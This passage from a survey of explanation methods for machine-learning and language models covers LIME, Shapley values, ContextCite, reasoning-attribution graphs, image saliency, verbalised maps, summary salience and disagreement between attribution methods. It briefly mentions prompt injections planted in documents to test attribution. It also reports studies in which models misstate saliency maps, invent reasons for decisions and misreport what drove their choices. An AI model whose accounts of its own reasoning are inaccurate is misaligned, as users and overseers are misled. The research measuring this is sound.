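Knab and colleagues sort the known problems with LIME into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Most of the fixes they survey change one or more of LIME's steps, and improving one property can worsen another. For example, using more samples makes an explanation more stable but slower to compute. The survey helps readers choose a variant for a given kind of data, but it doesn't identify one that solves all five problems.

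Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, make a more basic criticism that applies even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. They argue that a feature should get no credit for an input if the model doesn't use it there and it isn't statistically related to a feature the model does use. Both LIME and Shapley values break this rule for models that work differently in different regions of the input space.

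In a simplified version of their example, a model outputs the first of two numbers if a switch is off and the second if it is on. Suppose the switch is off and both numbers are 2, while on average both numbers are 0 and the switch is on half the time. The output is 2, and the Shapley values are 1.5 for the first number, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the switch. The second number gets a quarter of the credit although the model never used it. This happens because, when the switch is among the missing parts, SHAP averages over both its positions, including the one in which the second number matters.

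Shapley values explain why the output differs from the average output, so a defender could reply that the second number is relevant because it is part of how the model behaves on average. That difference is reasonable to ask about, but most people mean something else when they ask what determined this output.

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much worse a model predicts each data point without a given feature, and groups data points for which the same features matter. Each input then gets its group's average scores. This keeps irrelevant regions out of the explanation, but requires training a new model for every feature left out. It is also a form of leave-one-out, so two features that carry the same information would both score close to zero.

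### Surrogates for language models

ContextCite applies LIME's approach to the text that a language model receives along with a question. The parts are usually sentences, and the output is the probability of the model's original response, or of one statement in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made three main choices:

- They sample all subsets of the sentences with equal probability and don't weight them by closeness. The scores are therefore average effects in a text with about half of its sentences missing.
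- They fit the formula to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a linear formula can't respect the limits of 0 and 1. In the three-sentence example, the fit then predicts 0.96 for the original text instead of 1.1.
- They use LASSO, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter to any one statement.

The third choice keeps the number of runs low. For a text of 98 sentences, ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs, but LASSO can work with fewer if most of the true coefficients are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a 98-sentence article about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear formula fitted well.

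To check that few sentences matter in general, they counted the sentences whose individual removal changed the response's probability by at least a factor of two. This count misses redundant sentences. If five sentences each state the answer, removing any one of them changes nothing. A random ablation removes all five only once in 32 times, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations does, and ContextCite would then give every sentence a score of about zero. Using 256 ablations would make this very unlikely, though each of the five sentences would still have only a small score.

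The best evidence for ContextCite comes from tests with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change a model's response. The experimenters had planted the injections, so they knew which text was responsible. ContextCite ranked that text first more than 95% of the time, both for attacks written by hand and for those found by optimisation. However, an injection is easy to identify because a single passage has a large effect and nothing else in the text duplicates it.

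Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of attribution from ordinary citation. A citation should support a statement, while ContextCite looks for the text that led the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, no sentence supports the claim, but ContextCite should still find the misread sentence. They used ContextCite to check a model's answers by giving the model only the highest-scoring sentences and asking it whether its answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones much better than giving it the whole text.

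ContextCite needs a new set of runs for every response, a cost that AT2 avoids by learning fixed coefficients for the attention heads.

### Influence through the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A sentence in the prompt may then affect the answer mainly through a reasoning step, and a method that scores only direct effects on the answer would underrate it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes a method called CAGE to correct this:

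1. For every sentence that the model wrote, score all earlier sentences, including the model's own. Any attribution method will do.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. These are the links of the graph.
3. To find how much a prompt sentence influenced the answer, multiply the links along each route from one to the other and add up the products.

If A is the table of links and I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the total over all routes is A·(I − A)⁻¹. This is similar to attention rollout, except that the routes run through written sentences instead of layers.

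For example, suppose that a prompt has two sentences and the model writes one reasoning step before its answer. The step draws 0.9 on the first sentence and 0.1 on the second. The answer draws 0.7 on the step, 0.1 on the first sentence and 0.2 on the second. Counting only direct links, the second sentence looks twice as important as the first. Counting the routes through the step as well gives

first sentence: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73

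second sentence: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

CAGE improved the deletion curve in all 80 comparisons reported for the main tests, which covered five attribution methods, three datasets and up to four models. The average improvement was 16% on arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets. Another test on the arithmetic problems measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received roughly their fair share of the credit. CAGE raised this proportion from 0.26 to 0.44 for the larger Llama model when applied to sentence removal, so it still missed more than half. It made almost no difference for that model when applied to integrated gradients. This test assumes that a model uses every sentence a person would need.

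Because CAGE rescales the links into each sentence to add up to 1, the prompt always receives all of the credit for the answer. If a model takes a reasoning step from memory, CAGE still traces that step back to the prompt. Discarding negative scores also hides sentences that counted against the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* acknowledges that these scores can be informative, but reports that keeping them made the results considerably worse.

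### Models that return only text

LIME and ContextCite need probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) built a method for models that return only text. They first collect many prompts and responses from the model they want to explain, and train a small network to score how well a response fits a prompt. The network learns to give higher scores to real pairs than to mismatched ones, and to the model's own responses than to those of people or other models. They then train a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that make a given part of the response fit.

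The finished system explains a response without running the original model. This takes little compute, but it changes what the explanation is evidence of. LIME's surrogate approximates how a model responds to changes in one particular input, whereas this system has learned which prompts and responses usually go together. If a model produces an unusual response for an unusual reason, the system is unlikely to identify that reason.

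In one check, the fit-scoring network had to distinguish a sentence's true source from a distractor on the same topic. It was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a version trained only to recognise the model's style. But another language model wrote both the sources and the distractors, so the check tests whether the network recognises relevant sentences, not influential ones.

Rezaee and colleagues also compared several methods on biographies that a language model wrote from lists of facts. They recorded how often one method's top-scoring fact was among the top facts of another:

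| Method | Agreement with leave-one-out |
|---|---|
| LIME, using probabilities | 76% |
| Their trained system | 58% |
| Attention in the last layer | 43% |
| Attention rollout | 12% |

LIME's first place is unsurprising, since it also removes sentences. The trained system does fairly well for one that never runs the model, though some of the agreement may come from facts that are obviously relevant to the sentence.

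### Black-box maps of images

With images, a simple black-box method is occlusion, which covers one square of a grid at a time. It is leave-one-out for images, so it misses anything that appears twice. RISE instead covers random parts of the picture thousands of times. *AnswerMap* (2026) proposes a method that needs far fewer runs. It cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows each band to the model on its own, and asks whether the object in question is in it. The score of the cell where row i crosses column j is

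Mᵢⱼ = (probability of "yes" for row i) × (probability of "yes" for column j)

This requires only the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no". It tests whether a part is sufficient, not necessary, so redundancy doesn't reduce the scores. If the answer appears at both the top and bottom of a page, both bands score highly.

But multiplying row scores by column scores can give high scores to regions that don't contain the object. If a picture is divided into quarters, with one dog in the top left and another in the bottom right, both rows and both columns contain a dog. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 for each row and column, all four quarters score 0.81, including the two without a dog.

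To test the maps, the *AnswerMap* researchers greyed out the highest-scoring eighth of each picture and counted how many correct answers changed. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Map | Questions about text in pictures | Questions about scenes |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
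| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

AnswerMap did slightly better than occlusion with about a quarter of the runs. The regions it identifies clearly matter to the answers, but it builds the map by asking the model new questions about strips of the picture, which the model may process differently from the whole. *AnswerMap* describes reliance on the image as guaranteed, because the strips differ only in their content. This is true of the map, but the model could still have produced its original answer from memory.

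Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, need only text from the model. They remove one object at a time with an AI image editor, which fills the gap with a plausible background, so the altered picture looks natural. The model describes each version of the picture five times, and the object's score is

1 − average similarity between descriptions of the original and descriptions of the edited picture

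Another model measures the similarity by turning each description into a list of numbers. A model's descriptions of the same picture also vary, so even an object with no effect scores above zero. The ranking of objects within a picture is therefore more meaningful than their scores.

Wen and colleagues collected 16,289 descriptions from people of the same 307 scenes and their edited versions, and compared them with those of 19 models. The models agreed with people about the most important object in 57–65% of scenes, while people agreed with each other in 73%. Removing a large or central object changed the models' descriptions more than people's, but removing a person changed the models' descriptions less. Using the same measure for both is fairer than comparing a model's attention map with a record of where people looked. However, the measure still relies on removing one object at a time,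 so if a scene contained two similar dogs, each would probably score low for both models and people.

### What an explanation costs

The table gives the number of times that each method runs the model to explain one output:

| Method | Runs per explanation |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, n parts | n + 1 |
| Exact Shapley values, n parts | 2ⁿ |
| LIME, original experiments | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP, 2026 tabular comparison | 200 each |
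| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Occlusion, 8 × 8 grid | 65 |
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 grid | 16 |
| Wen and colleagues' object removal, 3 to 6 objects | 20 to 35 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' trained system | 0 after training |

Some runs take more work than others. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a large random forest five thousand times in less than three seconds on a laptop, but took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. ContextCite only scores an existing response, and AnswerMap needs a single token per band. Wen and colleagues' method produces a full description in every run, and someone also has to edit the pictures and check that the objects are gone.

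## Structured summaries of what a model took in

A heat map covers one input and one output, so someone who wants to know what a model generally relies on may have to look through hundreds of them. Shorter summaries can be computed from the maps or come from the model, which either summarises a document or rates how much different pieces of information matter. A computed summary is no more reliable than the maps it is based on. A model's own summary or rating is a new output, which the model may have produced differently from the decision that needs explaining.

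### Choosing a few explanations to stand for many

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced along with LIME, is for people who have time to read only B explanations. It picks B inputs whose LIME explanations together show as many of the important features as possible:

1. Explain every input with LIME. Put the sizes of the coefficients, ignoring their signs, into a table W with one row per input and one column per feature.
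2. Give each feature j an overall importance, Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ), which is higher for features that appear in many explanations.
3. Add the input that raises the coverage of the selection most, and repeat until there are B inputs.

The coverage of a selection V is

c(V) = sum of Iⱼ over all features that appear in at least one explanation in V

Suppose LIME has explained four online posts, and every word it lists has a coefficient of 1. "Posting" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3, or about 1.73. "Host" appears in two and scores about 1.41, and the other words score 1 each.

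| Post | Words in the explanation | Coverage on its own | Gain once post 1 is in the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | – |
| 2 | Posting, church | 2.73 | 1 |
| 3 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 4 | faith, gospel | 2 | 2 |

If B is 2, SP-LIME picks posts 1 and 4. Post 4 has the lowest coverage on its own, but everything in it is missing from post 1. Picking one input at a time always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, though it may not find the best selection.

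Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with crowd workers, using the posts about Christianity and atheism. The workers saw explanations of six posts and chose which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The classifier with the higher test accuracy was the wrong choice, because it relied on words like "Posting". Workers were generally good at this task, but they did much better when SP-LIME picked the posts than when the posts were random. In another experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Over three rounds they removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME's selection and 157 with a random one, and the retrained classifiers did better on web pages the workers had never seen. This is good evidence that the selection is useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations.

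SP-LIME inherits any errors in the explanations it selects from. It also favours features that appear often, so a small selection may omit a feature that decides only a few cases, even if those cases matter most.

### Comparing maps with regions that people marked

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, sort a model's predictions by how far each map overlaps with the part of the input that a person considers relevant. Let S be the set of pixels or words that the map highlights, and G the set that people marked. The three measures are

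IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

where G ∩ S contains what is in both sets and G ∪ S what is in either. For example, if a person marked 10 patches and the map highlights 5, of which 4 are among the 10, the scores are 4/11 = 0.36, 4/10 = 0.4 and 4/5 = 0.8. The map stays mostly inside the marked region but covers less than half of it.

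Combining these scores with whether the prediction was right gives eight patterns:

| What the map highlights | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same region as people | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Only part of the marked region | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The marked region and a lot else | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Mostly other things | Sufficient context | Distractor |

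Boggust and colleagues sorted a model's classifications of skin lesion photographs, as cancerous or benign, in this way and showed them to a dermatologist. The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing cancerous lesions where the map matched the lesion. Maps that included the surrounding skin were also acceptable, since cancerous cells can lie beyond the lesion's visible edge. But in many pictures the map highlighted skin far from the lesion, or artefacts that appeared only in benign pictures, and the dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model". Someone looking at a few random pictures could easily have missed these cases or thought they were rare.

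The conclusion comes from a single half-hour session and depends on how accurate the maps are. The maps showed the five superpixels with the largest positive LIME coefficients. If a lesion is smaller than five superpixels, some of the highlighted area must lie outside it, even if the model used only the lesion. Low overlap can therefore mean that the model relied on the wrong thing or that the map is wrong, and the scores don't show which. The names of the patterns are also too strong. "Sufficient subset" suggests that the highlighted part is enough for the prediction, but to check that, someone would have to show the model only that part.

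### Putting a map into words

Heat maps are hard for non-experts to read, so several researchers have tried to turn them into sentences. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to do this. One fills in a template with the highest-scoring words and phrases. The other gives GPT-3.5 the text with a score after each word, as in "girl (−0.31)", and asks it to explain the prediction. The maps came from applying integrated gradients to BERT models that classify film reviews and news articles.

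Ten people with a background in computational linguistics guessed what the model had predicted, using the text and one kind of explanation, and rated the explanations from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Film reviews: correct guesses | Film reviews: helpfulness | News: correct guesses | News: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 90.8% | 4.73 | 79.8% | 5.26 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 79.5% | 4.65 |
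| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 77.6% | 5.63 |

People also found GPT-3.5's explanations the easiest to understand on both datasets. But on the news articles, they guessed slightly worse with the explanations they rated most helpful.

GPT-3.5 often misreported the maps. In 27.5% of its explanations of film reviews, it misinterpreted the negative scores, apparently treating them as signs of negative sentiment. It also described some of the lowest-scoring words as important, and in one case it changed a reviewer's "good premise" to "bad premise". The template avoids these errors because it can only insert words that have high scores. Feldhus and colleagues use the term explainer-faithfulness for how well a verbal explanation matches the map. The explanation also needs the map to match the model, which is a separate requirement.

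Newer models make fewer mistakes but still make some. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), a program checked what a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote about three kinds of attribution map and confirmed 87–92% of its claims. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested models' accounts of SHAP scores for decisions about people. Every model reported at least 90% of the feature values correctly, but the two small models got the direction of a feature's effect right only 71–76% of the time.

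The errors are systematic, which makes them worse. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* attributes some of them to the models relying on prior expectations instead of the scores. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an unfavourable decision, the models made up a reason. In one comparison, the accounts identified the most important feature correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men. A reader could not notice these errors from the text, because an explanation that fits common expectations sounds right.

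### Summaries that get shorter

A summary can itself also be evidence of what a model prioritises. A model that has to summarise a document in 10 words must leave out nearly everything, and it presumably keeps what it treats as most important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure salience, which here means priority in a summary, not influence on an output.

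1. The model under study summarises every document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words.
2. GPT-4o reads summaries of a sample of documents and writes questions that they answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?"
3. Software groups questions that ask for the same thing, and the researchers merge the groups that still overlap. One question from each group becomes a topic.
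4. A small Llama model answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into separate claims.
5. Another model checks which of these claims follow from each summary.

If Aₜ is the set of claims in the answer to question t, and e(a, s) is 1 if claim a follows from summary s and 0 otherwise, the summary's score for the question is

f(t, s) = (1/|Aₜ|) · sum of e(a, s) over all claims a in Aₜ

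The content salience map is a table with a row for each question and a column for each length. Its entries are averages over Dₜ, the documents that answer the question:

CSM(t, l) = (1/|Dₜ|) · sum of f(t, summary of d in l words) over all documents d in Dₜ

For example, take a longer article about the laboratory in Turin. Its map might look like this:

| Question | Claims in the full answer | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words |
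|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the laboratory? | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| What does it work on? | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| When does the canteen close? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 10-word summary mentions Turin but not the district, so the location scores 0.5. If a second article's 10-word summary gives its laboratory's full location, the average for that cell is 0.75. If the second article doesn't mention a canteen, it doesn't affect the last row.

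This method has a clear advantage over maps of the input because it scores pieces of information rather than passages, so repetition in the document doesn't affect the score. Sentences A and B of the running example would count as one fact, whereas leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. However, the score doesn't show which sentence the model took the fact from.

A question's score also depends on how long its answer is. A summary can give a laboratory's location in three words, but it can't repeat twelve statistical results, so a question about statistics will tend to score low even if the model treats it as important. This may partly explain why statistical results scored only 2.5 out of 5 in summaries of clinical trials, although all three physicians who rated the question gave it 5.

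### What the summaries showed, and what random summaries showed

Trienes and colleagues applied the method to 13 models from 2023 and 2024. They used 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. They chose these texts partly because summaries of them are rare, so the models were less likely to have learned from training data what people include in such summaries.

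The models had clear priorities. For clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries usually gave the focus of the study and the condition it treated, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. A topic's frequency in the documents didn't determine its priority. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts regularly included them.

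Trienes and colleagues used two measures of how consistent these choices were. First, they compared the individual claims that a model included in five runs, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The average was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other datasets. Second, they compared how the runs ranked the questions, and the average correlation was 0.98.

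The 0.98 is much weaker evidence of stable priorities than the agreement on individual claims, though it looks more impressive. Trienes and colleagues also scored random summaries of the same lengths, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. This is probably because text picked at random is more likely to answer a question if the answer is short or the document repeats it, and over a hundred or so documents this gives almost the same ranking every time. The α used to measure agreement on individual claims corrects for chance.

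The comparison with people has the same problem. Eighteen experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer each question. The table shows how well their ratings correlated with the summaries, and with each other:

| Documents | Random summaries and people | Models' summaries and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Related work | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
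| Astrophysics | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Meetings | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.24 | – |

On average, the models' summaries agreed with the experts barely more than random ones did, and for two of the four kinds of document they agreed less. For related work and astrophysics, the experts disagreed so much among themselves that no method could have done well. Meetings are the best test because the experts agreed most about them, and four of the models with individually reported results reached 0.51 to 0.59 there, far above the random summaries. But on clinical trials, where the experts also agreed moderately well, none of the individually reported models did much better than random. So it's hard to say from these data whether language models and experts have similar priorities.

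### What models emphasise on contested questions

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, used length limits to study how models answer questions like "Should we abolish capital punishment?" The models had no document to summarise, so the results concern what a model brings up and how much weight it appears to give it. They asked eight models about each of 28 topics five times at each length setting (50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and no limit), which produced 6,645 responses after a few refusals.

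For every topic, they used an existing list of arguments, 243 in all, which a professional debater had written for both sides. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each response asserted an argument, mentioned it only to dismiss it or left it out. It agreed with two human annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan then measured emphasis in five ways:

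- **Coverage** is the share of the listed arguments that a response asserts.
- **Priority** depends on how well an argument survives as the limit falls from 200 words to 50. An argument is "core" for a model if the model asserts it in at least half of the runs at all four of these lengths. Arguments that reach this threshold only at some lengths are "contextual", and those that appear but never reach it are "marginal".
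- **Elaboration** is the share of the response's words that go to the argument. If two arguments share a clause, each gets half of its words. In a 200-word response, an argument with 30 words of its own and half of a 10-word clause scores 35/200, or 0.175.
- **Position** is which side the first argument is on.
- **Assertion asymmetry** is how much the balance between the sides shifts when dismissed arguments no longer count.

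No model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average, even with a 1,000-word limit. Between 13.4% and 22.2% were core. The models with fewer core arguments were mostly those whose responses varied more from run to run, so a small core doesn't necessarily mean a model is more selective.

To look for a political lean, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan labelled the sides of 19 topics as libertarian or authoritarian and the sides of 9 topics as economically left or right, with two topics in both groups. An average above zero means more emphasis on the libertarian or left side. The lists have slightly more arguments on those sides, so a model that treated every argument equally would score 0.04 on the first scale and 0.06 on the second.

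| Measure, average of eight models | Libertarian | Economic left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of all arguments | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Priority | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Elaboration | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Responses that open on this side | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Assertion asymmetry | +0.07 | +0.03 |

All eight models leaned libertarian and left on coverage, priority and elaboration. The social (libertarian) lean is better established than the economic (left) lean, which rests on only nine topics and is doubtful for Grok 4. Grok 4's economic coverage score was slightly below what equal treatment would give, and its priority score was above that level by less than the variation between runs.

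The models also dismissed 9.6% of the authoritarian arguments they opened with, compared with 2.0% of the libertarian ones. Checking only whether both sides are present would miss differences like these. But the differences don't show that the emphasis is wrong, because a fair answer might well spend more words on the stronger arguments. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan make the same point about their results.

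### Models' ratings of their own priorities

Trienes and colleagues also tried the much easier method of asking the models what they consider important, using nearly the same instructions they gave the experts. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the priorities in their own summaries, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. That average is at least clearly better than the random baseline of 0.02.

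Some of the mismatch is noise. When a model rated the same questions again in a different order, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.45 on average. With ratings this unstable, the correlation with the summaries could hardly exceed about 0.66 (the square root of 0.45 × 0.98), even if the model's underlying priorities were the same in both tasks. Noise doesn't explain all of the mismatch, because GPT-4o's ratings were much more stable, at 0.76, but still correlated at only 0.50 with its summaries.

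Rating what a summary should contain is also not the same as reporting what drove a decision. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested decisions directly. Four models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, chose between two options that differed in four attributes, such as two drugs with low, medium or high efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's earlier choices:

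log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁·d₁ + β₂·d₂ + β₃·d₃ + β₄·d₄

Here d is how many levels better A is than B on an attribute, and β is the weight the model generally gives that attribute. The attribute with the largest product β·d in favour of the chosen option counts as the driver. Suppose β is 1 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, and the model chooses A, which is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. The products are 1 and 1.6, so safety counts as the driver of this choice, even though efficacy generally has more weight.

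The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases. Many of the mismatches occurred where the two largest products were nearly equal. The model's answer differed from the driver in 42.0% of those cases, compared with 11.0% of cases where one product was clearly larger. However, 61.0% is less impressive than it sounds for a choice between four attributes, because often only one or two of them favoured the chosen option.

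The formula could have been wrong about which attribute drove the choice, so Freedman and Toni also tested the effect of removing attributes. In 314 cases where the formula and the model disagreed, removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The models' answers were therefore less reliable than the formula's but still informative.

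*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports more encouraging results. The study fine-tuned models on example decisions that followed randomly generated attribute weights, then asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The models reported the weights reasonably well, and because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what sounds sensible. Further training made their reports more accurate, including for preferences that the fine-tuning had not created. But a model that reports its general weights accurately can still be wrong about a particular decision, as the example with the drugs shows.

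### Connecting a summary to a decision

The main limitation of a model-written summary is that summarising is a separate task from making the decision. A model that summarises a job application in 20 words might mention the applicant's degree and experience, then reject the applicant because of an employment gap that the summary left out. The summary and the decision would be consistent, since a good summary serves a general reader, but the summary would also sound like a plausible account of the decision.

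A general summary of a patient's notes may include a knee injury, which is irrelevant to someone assessing the risk of pancreatic cancer. *Decision-Focused Summarization* (Hsu and Tan, 2021) presents a method that selects sentences from which a model makes nearly the same decision as it does from the full text, while avoiding repetition. Hsu and Tan tested it by summarising a restaurant's first ten reviews to predict its future rating. Its summaries preserved the model's decision much better than those of ordinary summarisers, and they were the only ones that helped people do better than chance at predicting which of two restaurants would get the higher rating. However, the method tests only whether the selected sentences are sufficient, and other sentences in the full text might be sufficient too.

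Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested both sides. Eight models (four of which are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning) either matched clients with financial advisors or rated how risky a prompt was, and named the three factors that influenced them most. For each factor f, Pawar and colleagues calculated

necessity of f = share of trials in which changing f changes the output

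sufficiency of f = share of trials in which keeping f and removing the other factors preserves the output

| | Matching advisors | Rating prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| A factor it left out beat one it named, necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| A factor it left out beat one it named, sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

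The last two rows probably make the models look worse than they are. For advisors, those rows compare the best of up to 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones, and each score comes from only three trials, so some unnamed factors will score higher by chance. The models did better in aggregate, where the factors they named most often when matching advisors also mattered most on average, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity. Self-reports may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a model generally relies on, even when they are unreliable for a single decision.

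The same kind of test could show whether a content salience map says anything about a decision:

1. Give the model a document, have it make the decision, and record the probability of that decision.
2. In a separate session, have it summarise the document at several lengths, and rank the facts by how short a summary can be and still include them.
3. For each fact, find every passage that states it, and replace them all with neutral text of the same length. As the tests by Yuan and colleagues showed, covering just one copy can make an important fact look irrelevant.
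4. Run the decision again and record how far the probability falls. Replacing random passages of the same length gives a control.
5. Check whether the facts that survive in the shortest summaries are also the ones whose removal changes the decision most.

In the three-sentence example, a short summary would probably keep the location and drop the canteen. Replacing both A and B would make the correct answer much less likely, and replacing C would not change its likelihood, so the summary would pass. If the question were when the canteen closes, the same summary would fail because it leaves out the only fact that matters.

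The test should also include random summaries, since they did so well in the comparisons by Trienes and colleagues. If the facts in random summaries predict the decision as well as the facts the model chose to keep, the model's choice has not improved the prediction.

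## What attribution scores cannot establish

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one attribution method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. More careful computation would remove only some of this disagreement, because a single number per feature can't convey everything people want to know about how a model responds to that feature.

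### How much methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news sentences and photographs. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Another, rank agreement, counts only the features that both methods put in the same position. If one method ranks "Turin" first, "laboratory" second and "home" third, and another swaps the first two, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 1/3.

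On the news sentences, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. This overstates the disagreement, because two methods could pick the same 11 words and still score 0 if they ranked each one differently. Feature agreement can make methods look more similar than they are. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features in a table of criminal defendants, but two random selections of five from seven share 71% of their features on average.

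On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when both scored the same superpixels. It was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared methods on text, using a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The table gives some of their results for film reviews, as Kendall's τ over all the words. (DeepLIFT scores inputs by comparing the network's internal values with those for a baseline. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two fast ways to estimate Shapley values, based on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.)

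| Methods compared | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| LIME and attention (rollout for DistilBERT) | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A τ of 0.11 is little better than chance, but part of the disagreement may come from how the methods order unimportant words, as in Jain and Wallace's comparison. For one sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01.

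### Different questions or errors

Much of the disagreement between attribution methods follows the distinction between sensitivity and contribution. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second estimates contribution, so all four methods can be right even when they disagree.

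*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 12 attribution methods and 90 networks that classify heart recordings. Correlations between methods that measure contributions relative to a baseline ranged from 0.34 to 0.96, while correlations between different families of methods were all low.

A single method can give different results when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) cites an earlier finding that covering parts of a picture with a grey square highlights different areas depending on the size of the square.

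*GRANITE* (2026) separates two sources of disagreement between attribution methods. One is interaction, where a feature's effect depends on other features. The other is how each method fills in missing features. If a feature is correlated with others, this choice can change its score even without interaction.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices like these, which seems too strong. In the three-sentence example, leave-one-out gives sentences A and B scores of 0, and Shapley values give them 0.4 each. The two methods remove different sets of sentences, but anyone who knows that can infer from the disagreement that A and B interact and are probably redundant.

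Errors are easiest to identify when two methods estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so a τ of 0.11 between them suggests that at least one was often far off for DistilBERT. For a short sentence, computing the Shapley values exactly could show which.

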